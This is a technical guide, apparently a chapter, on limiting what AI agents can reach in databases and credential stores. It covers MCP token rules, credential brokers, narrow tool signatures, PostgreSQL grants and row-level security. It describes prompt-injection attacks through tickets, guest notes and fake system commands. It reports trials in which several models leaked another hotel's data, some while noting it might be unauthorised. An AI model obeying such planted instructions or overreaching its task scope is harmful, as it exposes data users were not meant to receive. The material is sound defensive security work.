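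Model Context Protocol guidance gives practical reasons to avoid token passthrough. With it, the delivery company's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, and clients may bypass limits that the sales server is supposed to enforce. Someone with a stolen token could also use the sales server as a relay to extract data.

Two smaller rules prevent specific leaks. Clients must send access tokens in a header, never in the URL, which keeps the tokens out of most URL logs. Under the July 2026 changes listed in the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client must also not reuse its own login details with any authorisation server other than the one that issued them.

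The ban on passthrough meant that servers needed another way to log in to the services behind them. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 version offered no standard one. URL mode, added in November 2025, partly solves this by letting a server collect a credential from a user without passing it through the client or the model.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets a server ask the client to display a form for ordinary information, such as a user name, but not for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. For those, the server sends a web address. The client shows the user which site the address belongs to and asks for consent before opening it. The user then enters the key on that page, or logs in to the outside service there, and the server stores the result under the user's identity. The client receives only the user's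 consent to open the page.

The server also has to confirm that the person who opens the page is the person who made the original request. Otherwise an attacker could start the process, send the link to a colleague and end up with a session connected to the colleague's account. The link must not contain credentials or give access to anything without a further login.

A server that follows these rules acts as a credential broker: it stores the outside service's tokens and never sends them to the client. But the protocol can't enforce the rules. A badly written server can still ask for a password in a form, and a user can still paste one into the conversation without being asked.

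### The Corvic experiment

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI published the most detailed public test of a broker for agents, using their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026, they ran code inside the product's sandbox and tried to find the credentials the vault was using on its behalf.

Two experiments each had access to one connector, the product's name for a stored connection. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The evaluation used 16 probes, each with an expected result defined in advance, across seven control domains. Five probes concerned attaching credentials to the declared host, and one concerned whether an authorised connector worked. The other five domains had two probes each: environment variables, files, requests to other sites, whether the calling code could observe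 the credential, and cloud metadata.

As a positive control, the researchers required a request to GitHub to succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing. As negative controls, they sent requests to echo services, which are websites that return whatever they receive, and to unrelated services that require a login. Neither kind of service should have received a credential.

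All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub returned the details of a logged-in user, although the code had supplied no key. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none contained a recognisable secret. The code could read the file that lists its process's environment, but the file contained no credential. None of the 12 usual locations for credential files existed. The echo services returned no authorisation header, and OpenAI's service rejected the requests for lack of a login. Requests to the Amazon and Google metadata addresses timed out after six seconds.

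The FRED connector did not work, so only one of the two connectors completed an authenticated request. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault was configured to send it in a header, so the service returned an error saying the key was missing. The failure disclosed nothing and gave no one unauthorised access. Function was scored separately from security, so the failure does not appear as a failed probe. The FRED experiment is also weaker evidence about leaks, because the error does not show that the vault attached a credential at all.

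Sixteen probes are too few to estimate how often the vault would fail. Even if they had been chosen at random from possible attacks, a vault that failed 17% of such attacks would pass all 16 about one time in twenty, since $0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$. The researchers chose the probes deliberately, so they are right that a confidence interval would be meaningless here.

Kenney and colleagues also left out some of the harder cases, including redirects, domains that change their address between the check and the request, and a declared service that an attacker has taken over. They searched for known credential formats, so they could have missed an unfamiliar one. The experiment tested only what code in the sandbox could reach, so no one tried to mislead a model. They suggest that the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault.

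In this configuration, code used GitHub through the vault without the credential appearing in any of the places the researchers checked, which is the basic property a broker should have.

### What a broker leaves open

Kenney and colleagues also judged how much a vault reduces eight threats, scoring each threat by multiplying its likelihood and impact, both rated from 1 to 5. In their judgment, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4. Indirect prompt injection falls only from 25 to 12, and a connector with excessive rights from 20 to 15. These scores are expert opinions on an ordinal scale, so only their order is meaningful, and a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that a vault halves the danger. The ranking is still plausible, because a vault hides secrets but does not reduce the access they grant.

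If the retailer's payment key can issue refunds as well as list them, a broker that checks only the connection's name will attach the key to either kind of request. A rule that permits only reading would block refunds, but the key itself could still issue them if the rule had a mistake or someone stole the key from the broker. The retailer should use a read-only key if the provider offers one. A request made with a shared key, rather than under the manager's own identity, may also return data that the manager has no right to see.

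Brokers also collect many secrets in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised affected users to replace them. The incident shows that a store of secrets needs strong protection of its own and a quick way to replace everything in it. As Kenney and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

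The agent must also identify itself to the broker. If it uses a token that its own code can read, an attacker could steal that token and use the broker directly. The token should therefore expire with the session and work only from inside the sandbox. Agyn uses a related approach, in which each agent receives a network identity when it starts and the platform deletes that identity when the agent stops.

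A broker does not protect secrets in the data it returns, such as a password in a support ticket, and the agent's system may keep that data. Azure SRE Agent keeps its conversation history until someone deletes it, and Microsoft notes that this history can include excerpts from query results. A password in a result could therefore remain there long after the token used to fetch it has expired.

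## What should a tool let the model ask for?

A broker attaches the payment key to any request that the tool layer permits, and a database server uses its password in the same way. The harm a misled model can do therefore depends on which requests it can make. The first limit on those requests is the tool's signature, which is its name and the arguments it accepts.

Here are three tools that could answer the manager's question about revenue in the north. A vertical bar separates permitted values.

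```
run_sql(query: text)

get_sales(region: "north" | "south" | "east" | "west",
          from: date, to: date)

get_metric(metric: "revenue" | "orders" | "average_order_value",
           region: "north" | "south" | "east" | "west",
           week: date)
```

With `run_sql`, the model writes the whole query. It can compare two weeks of revenue or find customers who have stopped ordering, but it can also read the contents of `integration_tokens`. The tool treats all three queries as text, so only the database's permissions can block the third while allowing the other two.

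With `get_sales`, the model chooses three values and the developers write everything else. If both dates must fall within one year, there are $365 \times 366 / 2 = 66{,}795$ valid pairs of dates, and with four regions there are 267,180 possible calls. They all run the same query and return only days and revenue figures, so a reviewer doesn't have to examine each one.

With `get_metric`, the model requests a figure by name, and a semantic layer (a maintained set of metric definitions) supplies the query. A year of 52 weeks allows only 624 possible calls. The main benefit over `get_sales` is accuracy, since the model no longer has to add up daily figures or guess what the company counts as revenue. The two tools protect the payment key equally well, as long as the model cannot submit its own metric definitions.

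| Request | `run_sql` | `get_sales` | `get_metric` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the north, day by day | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average order value in the north last week | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customers in the north who have stopped ordering | Yes | No | No |
| The payment key | Yes, if the login can read the table | No | No |

Google offers a tool like `run_sql` for Cloud SQL, its hosted database service. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the `sqlStatement` argument accepts one or more statements separated by semicolons. One version of the tool also has a `user` field, which names the database user to connect as, and a `passwordSecretVersion` field, which appears to refer to a stored password. Passing a reference is much safer than passing the password itself, but a model that fills in `user` can still influence which login runs its query. The retailer should set the login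 in the server's configuration and leave both fields out of the tool's signature.

The number of arguments a tool takes is a poor guide to how narrow it is. *Designing SQL Tools for AI Agents* (Tahler, 2025), written for the tool platform Arcade, distinguishes operational tools, which have a defined purpose, from exploratory tools, which support unanticipated questions. Its operational example, `count_new_users_of_app`, accepts a time grouping from a fixed list, a yes-or-no choice about internal users and a row limit. Its exploratory example, `execute_select_query`, has ten arguments, but eight of them are free text for different parts of a query. The model can name any table in the argument for the `FROM` clause, so it can write nearly any query that it could write with `run_sql`.

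Tahler requires exploratory tools to be read-only, though a read-only agent can still read secrets. He also recommends limiting the login to the necessary tables, columns and rows, and turning exploratory tools into operational ones once a team knows which queries it needs. The retailer's analysts could start with `run_sql` and a restricted login, notice that managers ask about regional revenue every Monday, and write `get_sales` for them.

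### Binding values and choosing names

The query behind `get_sales` contains placeholders such as `:region`, and the server sends their values separately, a step called binding. If the model supplies a region that contains SQL, the database looks for a region with that name and finds no rows. *Getting Started*, the guide to Google's open-source MCP server for databases, MCP Toolbox, recommends custom tools of this kind, in which developers write the query ahead of time and the agent fills in specific parameters. MCP Toolbox also includes generic tools for people exploring a database or writing code, but presents its custom tools as the option for production agents.

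Binding prevents a value from changing the query, but the query itself may still return too much. Playbooks' *Toolbox for Databases MCP server* reproduces this example from the Toolbox documentation:

```sql
SELECT * FROM hotels WHERE name ILIKE '%' || $1 || '%';
```

The database binds the model's text to `$1` and returns every hotel whose name contains it. An empty value matches every hotel that has a name, and the asterisk returns every column, including any added later. This is harmless for a public list of hotels, but if the retailer used the same pattern on `customers`, one call could copy most of the table. A fixed query should list its columns, reject empty searches and limit the number of rows.

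Table and column names cannot be bound. The database must identify the table a query uses before it can check permissions or find the columns, so the name has to be part of the query's text. Binding a column name can also fail without an error. If the server runs `SELECT :column FROM daily_sales` and binds the value `revenue`, the database treats it as ordinary text and returns the word "revenue" once for each row.

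Suppose the retailer wants one tool that returns either revenue or the number of orders. The server can use an allowlist, which maps each permitted word to a column name that the developers chose:

```python
COLUMNS = {"revenue": "revenue", "order_count": "orders"}
column = COLUMNS[measure]      # any other word stops the call
query = f"SELECT day, {column} FROM daily_sales WHERE region = :region"
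```

The tool uses the model's word only to select an entry from the list and never puts it in the query. Some programmers instead put the model's text in quotation marks so that the database treats it as a name. Correct quoting stops the text from acting as a command, but if the tool lets the model choose the table, the model could still choose `integration_tokens`.

Some products support the same approach. Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* shows tools for its query engine that restrict an argument to a list of allowed values, or check a column reference against its table. The second check confirms that the column exists, but not that the agent should see it. A column of email addresses in `customers` would pass, so developers still need to decide which columns to offer.

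The server has to enforce these limits itself. The input schema shows the model which values are valid, but a faulty or hostile client can still send others.

### Servers whose checks failed

Some servers accept SQL from the model and inspect it before running it. In 2026 Akamai, a network and security company, reported flaws in three MCP servers for databases after reviewing about 300 official servers with an automated tool.

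The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, verified each user's login, assigned a clearance level and checked the query. But it didn't check the database name, one of the tool's five arguments, and its validator examined only part of the final query. Someone with access to a connected client could therefore run arbitrary commands on the database. Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the flaw. An allowlist of database names would have closed this gap.

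StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, had a weaker check. It confirmed only that a query began with `SELECT`, so it would accept a query on a table of passwords as readily as one on a sales table. When an operator made the server available over a network, anyone who could reach it could use its tools without logging in. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. StarTree added a login option in October 2025, but Akamai reports that the weak query check is still in the code.

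The third server, for Alibaba's RDS database service, shows that a narrow tool can also be unsafe. The affected component offered one tool, which searched descriptions of database tables, but it didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach it could learn table names and structures. Alibaba decided not to change it.

These are flaws that researchers found, not reports of stolen data. Three published examples from a review of 300 do not establish how common such flaws are, though Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. The review may have missed some flaws, and Akamai chose which ones to describe.

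A server with fixed queries doesn't need to check whether SQL is safe, because the model never supplies any. Its developers can still forget to check an argument or a login, which is a good reason for the database to enforce its own limits.

### The confused deputy

A server can also perform every check correctly and still carry out the wrong request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory.

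The compiler also saved debugging output to whatever file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority both from the user who ran it and from its own licence to write in the directory, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy considered making the compiler check file names, but users sometimes had legitimate reasons to save output in other directories, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added another sensitive file. Tymshare then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

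Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not give one to the compiler.

The retailer's sales server has a similar problem to the compiler. The model passes it the name of a region, but the name doesn't show whether the user may read that region's figures. The usual solution is an entitlement check, in which the server compares the requested region with a list of regions the user may see. This would stop a northern manager from reading the south's figures.

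Baig and colleagues argue that an entitlement check is not enough when a language model chooses the value. They call such a model a stochastic deputy, which they define by three properties:

- It holds authority over more resources than the current request needs, and selects which of them to use.
- Nothing guarantees that it selects correctly, and the same input may lead to different selections.
- It receives instructions and data through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible.

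The text of a support ticket can be enough to change which tenant an agent's request names. In a conventional application, the source code determines the tenant, so an attacker would have to change the code or steal a login.

Let $\mathcal{E}(p)$ be the set of tenants that a person $p$ is entitled to see, and let $\mathrm{Rows}(t)$ be the rows belonging to tenant $t$. If the model names the tenant and the server checks only entitlement, then

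$$\mathrm{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \mathrm{Rows}(t).$$

Suppose a director is allowed to see figures for both the north and the south, and asks for a report to send to staff in the north. An instruction in a ticket leads the model to request the south's figures too. The server checks that the director is entitled to them and returns them, so they may end up in the report. Each call satisfies $\mathrm{Reach}(p) \subseteq \mathrm{Allowed}(p)$, the earlier condition for non-misuse, but that condition is a weak protection for people with wide access. If an administrator manages every tenant, one misled call can reach any tenant's data.

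The researchers propose removing the choice of tenant from the tool. In their hotel example, `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` becomes `get_reservations(limit)`, and the server takes the hotel from the session.

### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested this change in 373 trials, using eight model configurations from five providers. Each agent worked for a user who was entitled to see data from three hotels but was working on only one. The tool server held the only database login. The researchers counted a leak whenever the server's log, rather than the agent's own report, showed a tool result containing a row from another hotel. A leaked row was therefore outside the current task, but the user may have been entitled to see it.

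They compared three arrangements. In the first, the tool had a hotel parameter and a correct entitlement check. The second removed the parameter. The third kept the parameter but added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, even if other text requested it.

In the most informative test, which used an ordinary request, the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures from another hotel.

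With the parameter, the agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials (63%, 95% confidence interval 48% to 76%), and the server returned it all 26 times. Several agents noted that the request might not be authorised but supplied the figures anyway.

In the 56 trials without the parameter, the server accepted no calls for another hotel, though at least 24 of the agents tried to make one. The number may be higher, because a valid call in the MCP trials could not name a hotel, so no attempt could appear in the log.

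With the parameter and the written prohibition, none of 33 trials leaked. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 10%.

The zero for the prohibition is an estimate of how often a model disobeys. If the true rate were 5%, 33 trials would still pass without a leak almost one time in five, since $0.95^{33} \approx 0.18$. More trials would make the estimate more precise, but only for similar requests, models and instructions. The zero without the parameter follows from the tool's signature, which has no argument for naming another hotel, so every attempt to request one would fail, assuming the server works as written.

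The evidence for the prohibition is also weaker than it looks from the total of 33 trials, because 15 of them used GPT-5.6 models, which declined the request even without the prohibition. Only the Claude trials show a change, from 18 leaks in 18 trials to none. This is a large effect, but with so few trials, the same statistical method gives an upper bound of about 18% on the leak rate. The researchers did not test the prohibition on the older GPT model or Gemini, the two that had followed planted instructions most often.

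In 12 of the 56 trials without the parameter, another hotel's data still leaked because the agent could alter its own scope outside the tool. The scope therefore has to be signed. The identity provider, the system that handles logins, signs the user's scope with a private key. The server can verify the signature, and any change to the scope makes it invalid. An agent without the private key cannot sign a different scope. The signed token is much like Hardy's capability, because it both identifies the data and authorises access to it.

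The company's production system uses signed tokens, unlike the test set-up. In seven tests, it rejected requests whose tokens were missing, altered or otherwise invalid. The researchers did not issue a valid token to test the full path, so these results show only that the server rejects bad ones. A signature doesn't prove that the right session is using the token, so the token needs the same protection as the one that identifies an agent to a broker.

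### How the models differed

The researchers also tried two attacks that were more obvious: a user message styled as a command from a privileged system, and an instruction hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. The table shows the leaks when the tool had a hotel parameter and no written prohibition.

| Model | Plausible request | False system command | Instruction in guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
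| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A model's response to one attack did not reliably predict its response to another. Claude resisted every planted instruction but always complied with the plausible request. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every false system command but ignored every guest note. The GPT-5.6 models refused all three attacks, so a team that tested only those models might conclude that the parameter was safe and later switch to a model that complies with one of the attacks.

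A model can also appear to refuse an instruction because it failed to understand what to do. One of the small models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, followed neither planted instruction, and in one case made no tool call at all. Baig and colleagues point out that it may not have understood the task.

The experiment used only one hotel system, and three of the four researchers work for the company that operates it. Each small model had only one trial per attack. The confidence intervals cover only repetitions of the tested requests, and a real attacker could try other wordings. Only three trials used a harmless request, all with Claude, so the experiment does not show how much useful work the narrower tool would prevent.

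The percentages for individual models are therefore weak evidence about other deployments. The stronger finding is that, in the main test, the entitlement check approved all 26 requests for another hotel, as designed.

### Who chooses the scope

The director may have a good reason to compare the north and the south. Under the narrower design, the director could select both regions in the application before asking the question. The application would then request a signed token for those two regions, and `get_sales(from, to)` would return only their figures.

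The token should cover only the current task, not everything the director may see. If it listed all four regions, removing `region` from the signature would make matters worse, because the tool would return all four on every call.

Baig and colleagues suggest that a separate tool could list the tenants a user is entitled to access, with the server checking the one selected. But if the model makes the selection, it can be misled into choosing the wrong tenant as easily as in the original call. The user should therefore make or confirm the choice through a part of the interface that the model does not control.

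The choice is simpler when only one value can be right. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* gives the example of a shop's chat agent that can read every customer's orders. With a general `execute_sql` tool, a malicious customer could trick the agent into returning another customer's orders. Google recommends a tool such as `lookup_active_order`, which filters by an identity set outside the agent's control, and warns that telling the agent to enforce the access rules is typically not enough.

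MCP Toolbox provides authenticated parameters for this purpose. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, explains in a review that the server fills these parameters from the signed-in user's token. The model does not supply the customer's identity and cannot replace it. Glama calls this row-level security, but the filter is in the tool's query, so another tool with the same database login could still read all the orders. Row-level security in the database would cover both tools.

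These precautions make some answers slower to get, and they are more useful in some settings than in others. The retailer could reasonably keep `region` in `get_sales` if its directors may see all regional totals and the agent shows the answers only to them. A company that stores data for competing hotels has more to lose if one hotel sees another's row, so it should remove the parameter.

### Five levels of least privilege

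A signature limits which calls the model can make, but an agent may still have too many tools or receive too much data from them. Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels. For the retailer, they could work as follows:

- Tool inventory: the sales agent sees `get_sales` but not a tool for issuing refunds.
- Invocation: the tool layer permits a call only if the current step needs it. A request to summarise tickets would not normally need sales figures.
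- Argument: the server restricts the dates and regions in each call.
- Data: the tool returns the columns needed for the answer and removes sensitive fields before the model sees them.
- Delegation: if the agent passes part of the work to another agent, that agent receives only the access its part requires.

A common mistake is to restrict which tools an agent has without restricting what it can do with them. An agent whose only approved tool is `run_sql` still has very wide access. Surapani and colleagues also warn against approving a broad tool before work begins, when nobody knows which calls will follow, and against relying on logs, which record a harmful call after it has happened.

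The invocation level is the hardest to enforce because ordinary code cannot easily determine whether a step needs a particular tool. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, a system that filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the task. PAuth is vulnerable to manipulated prompts, which can describe a broader task than the user intended. Fixed arguments and signed scopes avoid this problem because they don't require software to interpret the user's intentions.

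There is no agreed way to compare these systems. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring legitimate requests refused, delays and the burden on users, along with attacks prevented. If only prevented attacks counted, a tool layer that rejected every call would get a perfect score.

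## How should the database limit what the agent can read?

An agent with a read-only login can still run `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens`, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to consider the database safe once the login is read-only. The restriction is still worth having because it stops the agent from changing or deleting records.

"Read-only" can also describe a session setting rather than a permission. PostgreSQL, the open-source database that Supabase hosts, can start a session in read-only mode, but an agent that can send any SQL can normally switch that mode off. To protect the key, the retailer has to give the agent a login without permission to read the table that holds it.

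### The retailer's grants

In PostgreSQL, a role is an account that can hold permissions, and a `GRANT` statement adds one. An administrator could create a role for the sales server like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO sales_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON daily_sales TO sales_agent;
```

`LOGIN` lets the role connect, and the administrator sets its password separately. `USAGE` lets it look up tables in the `public` schema, a named group of tables. The last line lets it read `daily_sales`. The script doesn't mention the retailer's other tables, because a new role cannot read a table until someone grants permission.

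Suppose the agent has the flexible `run_sql` tool and a malicious support ticket leads it to request the tokens. The database responds:

```
SELECT * FROM integration_tokens;
ERROR:  permission denied for table integration_tokens
```

PostgreSQL checks permissions before it reads any rows, so a permission error contains the table's name but none of its data. Hiding the table in a subquery or join makes no difference, because the database checks every table a query uses. A program that inspects the SQL text has to recognise all these forms itself.

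The `sales_agent` role can still read most of the system catalogue, where PostgreSQL keeps table and column names and the source code of functions. If a developer has written an API key into a function, the role can probably read it. The retailer should move such keys to the broker.

PostgreSQL also has a predefined role, `pg_read_all_data`, which looks convenient for analytics. According to PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles*, its members can read every table and view as if they had been granted permission on each. Frost proposed the role in *New default role- 'pg_read_all_data'* because the existing methods didn't last. For instance, an ordinary grant on all tables covers only the tables that exist when it is issued.

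That permanence is a disadvantage for an agent. If the retailer adds another table of keys next year, an agent with `pg_read_all_data` can read it immediately, while an agent with the narrow grant can't read it until someone grants access. Mistakes are also easier to notice with the narrow grant, since a missing permission causes an error and an unnecessary one usually has no visible effect.

### Withholding and masking columns

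The manager who wants to know which customers have stopped ordering needs something from `customers`, but not email addresses. A grant can name the permitted columns:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, region, last_order_date)
ON customers TO sales_agent;
```

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives an example of column permissions on a table of accounts that includes password hashes. An ordinary user who requests the whole table gets a permission error, but can read the other columns by naming them. An agent that writes `SELECT *` would therefore fail and have to retry with specific columns. If the agent's role also has permission on the whole table, revoking its permission on a single column has no effect.

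Masking returns a column in an altered form. Baig and colleagues, whose hotel system appeared in the 373-trial experiment, pass every tool result through one function that masks telephone numbers and reduces dates of birth to a year. When they tested it on 500 production records, no six-character fragment of a telephone number or email address survived. They left guests' names visible because a front-desk manager who asks who is arriving today needs them.

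The function uses a column's name to decide whether to mask its values, so it masks a harmless switchboard number in a column called `phone` but misses a password that a customer typed into a column called `message`. It would also work poorly with `run_sql`, because a query can rename a column with `SELECT phone AS x`.

A database can apply the mask itself, which solves the renaming problem. But if it masks only the displayed value, a query can still filter on the original. An agent could count the customers whose number starts with 07, then 071, and so on until it has the whole number. Withholding the column prevents this and is always the better choice for a credential.

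### Views that run with their owner's rights

A view is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table. For example, this view shows only northern customers:

```sql
CREATE VIEW north_customers WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT customer_id, name FROM customers WHERE region = 'north';
```

PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains that, by default, the database checks access to the underlying table against the permissions of the view's owner. `sales_agent` can therefore read the view without any permission on `customers`. This lets the retailer expose only a few columns or rows of a sensitive table.

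CYBERTEC's *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL* warns that such a view is safe only with the `security_barrier` option. To save time, PostgreSQL may check the agent's conditions before the view's. Suppose the agent asks for rows where `name::int = 0`, which tries to convert each name to a number. If PostgreSQL attempts the conversion before it filters by region, the error message can quote a southern customer's name. The option makes PostgreSQL apply the view's filter first, except that functions marked as not revealing their inputs may still run before it.

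### Row-level security

A grant opens or closes a whole table or column. Row-level security adds a condition, called a policy, that the database applies to each row. If each manager has a separate database login, the retailer could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE daily_sales ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_regions ON daily_sales FOR SELECT
  USING (region IN (SELECT region FROM manager_regions
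                    WHERE manager = current_user));
```

`manager_regions` is a new table that lists the regions each manager may see. Each manager's login needs permission to read it, since PostgreSQL evaluates the policy with the rights of whoever runs the query. A northern manager then gets only northern rows, even from `SELECT * FROM daily_sales`. If someone enables row-level security but forgets to write a policy, ordinary users see no rows.

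Unlike a missing grant, a policy hides rows without raising an error. If the northern manager asks about the south, the query returns no rows, and the agent might report that the south had no sales. The server should return the permitted regions with every result so the agent can explain the gap. PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting can also replace silent filtering with an error. It is mainly for backups but would also suit a report that must be complete.

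Missing data can make the problem worse. Baig and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the rows in one large table of the hotel system had no tenant recorded. The filter hides these rows from everyone, which is safe but makes totals badly wrong.

Views can also bypass row-level security. When a view runs with its owner's rights, PostgreSQL applies the row policies for that owner, and a table's owner is normally exempt from the table's policies. If one administrator owns both `daily_sales` and a view of it, the view exposes every region's figures. In *Add SECURITY_INVOKER_VIEWS option to CREATE DATABASE*, Chavez (2026), who works at Supabase, calls views insecure by default for this reason. Chavez notes that the fix, the `security_invoker` option added in PostgreSQL 15, is easy to miss when creating a new view.

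With `security_invoker`, PostgreSQL applies the permissions and policies of the user running the query. That user then needs permission on the underlying table too, so the view can no longer hide columns from someone who queries the table directly. For each view, the retailer therefore has to choose between owner rights, which require a row filter in the view itself, and `security_invoker`, which relies on the underlying table's policies and column grants.

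### What can undo these limits

| Limit | What it stops | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Table grant | Reading any other table | Permissions from other roles; functions that run with higher rights |
| Column grant | Reading the withheld columns | A grant on the whole table; a view that includes the column |
| Mask | Displaying the original value | Renamed columns; filters on the original value; secrets in free text |
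| Owner-rights view | Reading the rest of the underlying table | A missing `security_barrier`; separate permission on the table |
| Row-level security | Reading other people's rows | Owner, superuser or `BYPASSRLS` roles; owner-rights views; a second, broader policy |

An administrator can exempt a role from every row policy by giving it `BYPASSRLS`. The `service_role` login in the Supabase demonstration had this kind of exemption. `pg_read_all_data` does not include `BYPASSRLS`, but PostgreSQL's documentation says an administrator may want to add it. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` applies the policies to a table's owner, but has no effect on superusers or `BYPASSRLS` roles.

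Permissions from other roles are easy to overlook. Let $G(r)$ be the permissions that administrators have granted directly to role $r$, and let $M(r)$ be the roles that $r$ belongs to. PostgreSQL also has a pseudo-role, `PUBLIC`, that includes everyone. Leaving aside ownership and superuser rights, the permissions available to $r$ are

$$\mathrm{Priv}(r) = G(r) \cup G(\mathrm{PUBLIC}) \cup \bigcup_{m \in M(r)} G(m).$$

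Each source of permissions can only add to what the agent can read. If `sales_agent` belongs to a `reporting` role that can read `integration_tokens`, revoking that permission from `sales_agent` changes nothing, because it never held the permission directly. The administrator has to end the membership or revoke the permission from `reporting`. PostgreSQL also shows a row by default if any applicable policy allows it, so adding a second policy can widen access. If a policy is marked as restrictive, it must allow the row as well.

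Some functions run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. Suppose an administrator wrote such a function, `get_token(provider)`, for a nightly job. Any role can call a new PostgreSQL function unless someone revokes that permission, so `sales_agent` could use it to fetch the payment key without access to the table. A few predefined roles are even more dangerous. Members of `pg_read_server_files` can read files on the database server regardless of table permissions, and according to the PostgreSQL documentation, such roles could lead to superuser access.

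**Query history.** Databases record recent queries so administrators can find slow ones. If a program wrote a key directly into a query, that record may contain the key. In PostgreSQL, members of `pg_monitor` can read the text of other sessions' queries, which is normally visible only to superusers. An agent that investigates slow queries might reasonably have this role, but the sales agent doesn't need it.

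**Pooled connections.** Opening a database connection takes time, so many servers reuse a pool of open connections. If the server stores the asker's scope in a connection and doesn't reset it, the next user inherits that scope. Baig and colleagues point out that the SQL would be correct and the audit trail would show nothing unusual.

They avoided the risk by opening a new connection for each request, and initially described the delay as negligible. When they measured it, each connection took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. The measurement included a private network link that many systems would not have. They now think a connection pool that resets the scope before each use would be better, but they haven't built one.

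**Faults in the database.** PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* describes a flaw that let a session keep using an old row policy after an administrator had removed the user's access. The old policy could apply until the session ended, which may take a long time if connections are pooled. Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026) reports that PostgreSQL's developers fixed 52 more vulnerabilities in November 2026. One let users call certain functions without the required permission. It had the lowest severity score of the 52, but others could let an attacker run code, including through a text search function.

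Grants therefore depend on a patched database, and version 14 no longer receives fixes. These flaws are also a good reason to keep narrow tools even after restricting the role, because an agent with `run_sql` can usually call built-in functions with any input, while one with `get_sales` cannot.

### Whose login runs the query

The grants above give the sales server one login, often called a service account, for all its users. This is simple and works well when every user is allowed to see the same data. When users have different permissions, it fails because the database cannot distinguish the northern manager from the southern one. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* identifies this problem as a key risk of agents that draw on several data sources.

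The alternative is to pass the user's identity to the database in each session. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an insurance claims agent that works this way. The model can write its own SQL, but Amazon's Lake Formation service filters the rows and columns by the user's role, so a query for all claims returns only the ones that user may see. The database can also log who asked, whereas queries made through a service account are all logged under that account.

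It would be a mistake to run the agent under each person's ordinary login. An administrator at the retailer may have permission to read `integration_tokens`, so a malicious ticket could extract the payment key whenever the administrator used the agent. If $a$ is the agent's role and $p$ is the person asking, the session should reach only data that both may see:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(p) \subseteq \mathrm{Priv}(a) \cap \mathrm{Allowed}(p).$$

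One way to do this in PostgreSQL is to create a separate agent login for each manager. Each login can read only `daily_sales` and `manager_regions`, and the row policy limits the rows to that manager's regions. The administrator also gets an agent login, which has no access to the tokens.

Separate logins are practical for twenty managers but awkward for thousands of customers. Larger systems often use one account and store the user's scope in the session. The agent must then be unable to change that scope. SQL Server, Microsoft's database, can make it read-only for the life of the connection. Baig and colleagues note that MySQL, which the hotel system uses, cannot do this with its user variables. A session can also change custom settings in PostgreSQL, so an agent that writes its own SQL could change the region. Fixed queries prevent this because the agent cannot send the command that changes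 the setting.

### PAR's analytics agent

PAR Technology makes software for over 300 restaurant businesses. Its agent answers questions such as "What were total sales last week?" The right answer might be $84,000 for a franchise owner with two restaurants and $9.2 million for a brand manager with 200. *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security*, PAR Technology's post on AWS's blog, describes how the company tries to give each person only their own figure.

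In the prototype, a model wrote SQL for the company's data warehouse, which runs on Databricks. The developers' first instinct was to put the user's business in the prompt and tell the model to filter by it. They concluded that a model could apply the filter ten thousand times and then omit it, and designed a different process:

1. Each request carries the user's tenant, business and administrator numbers, with a cryptographic signature that covers all three.
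2. A model checks whether the question matches a supported metric. If it is vague, the system asks the user to clarify.
3. Ordinary code uses the verified numbers to write filtered subqueries, which contain only the restaurants that the user may see.
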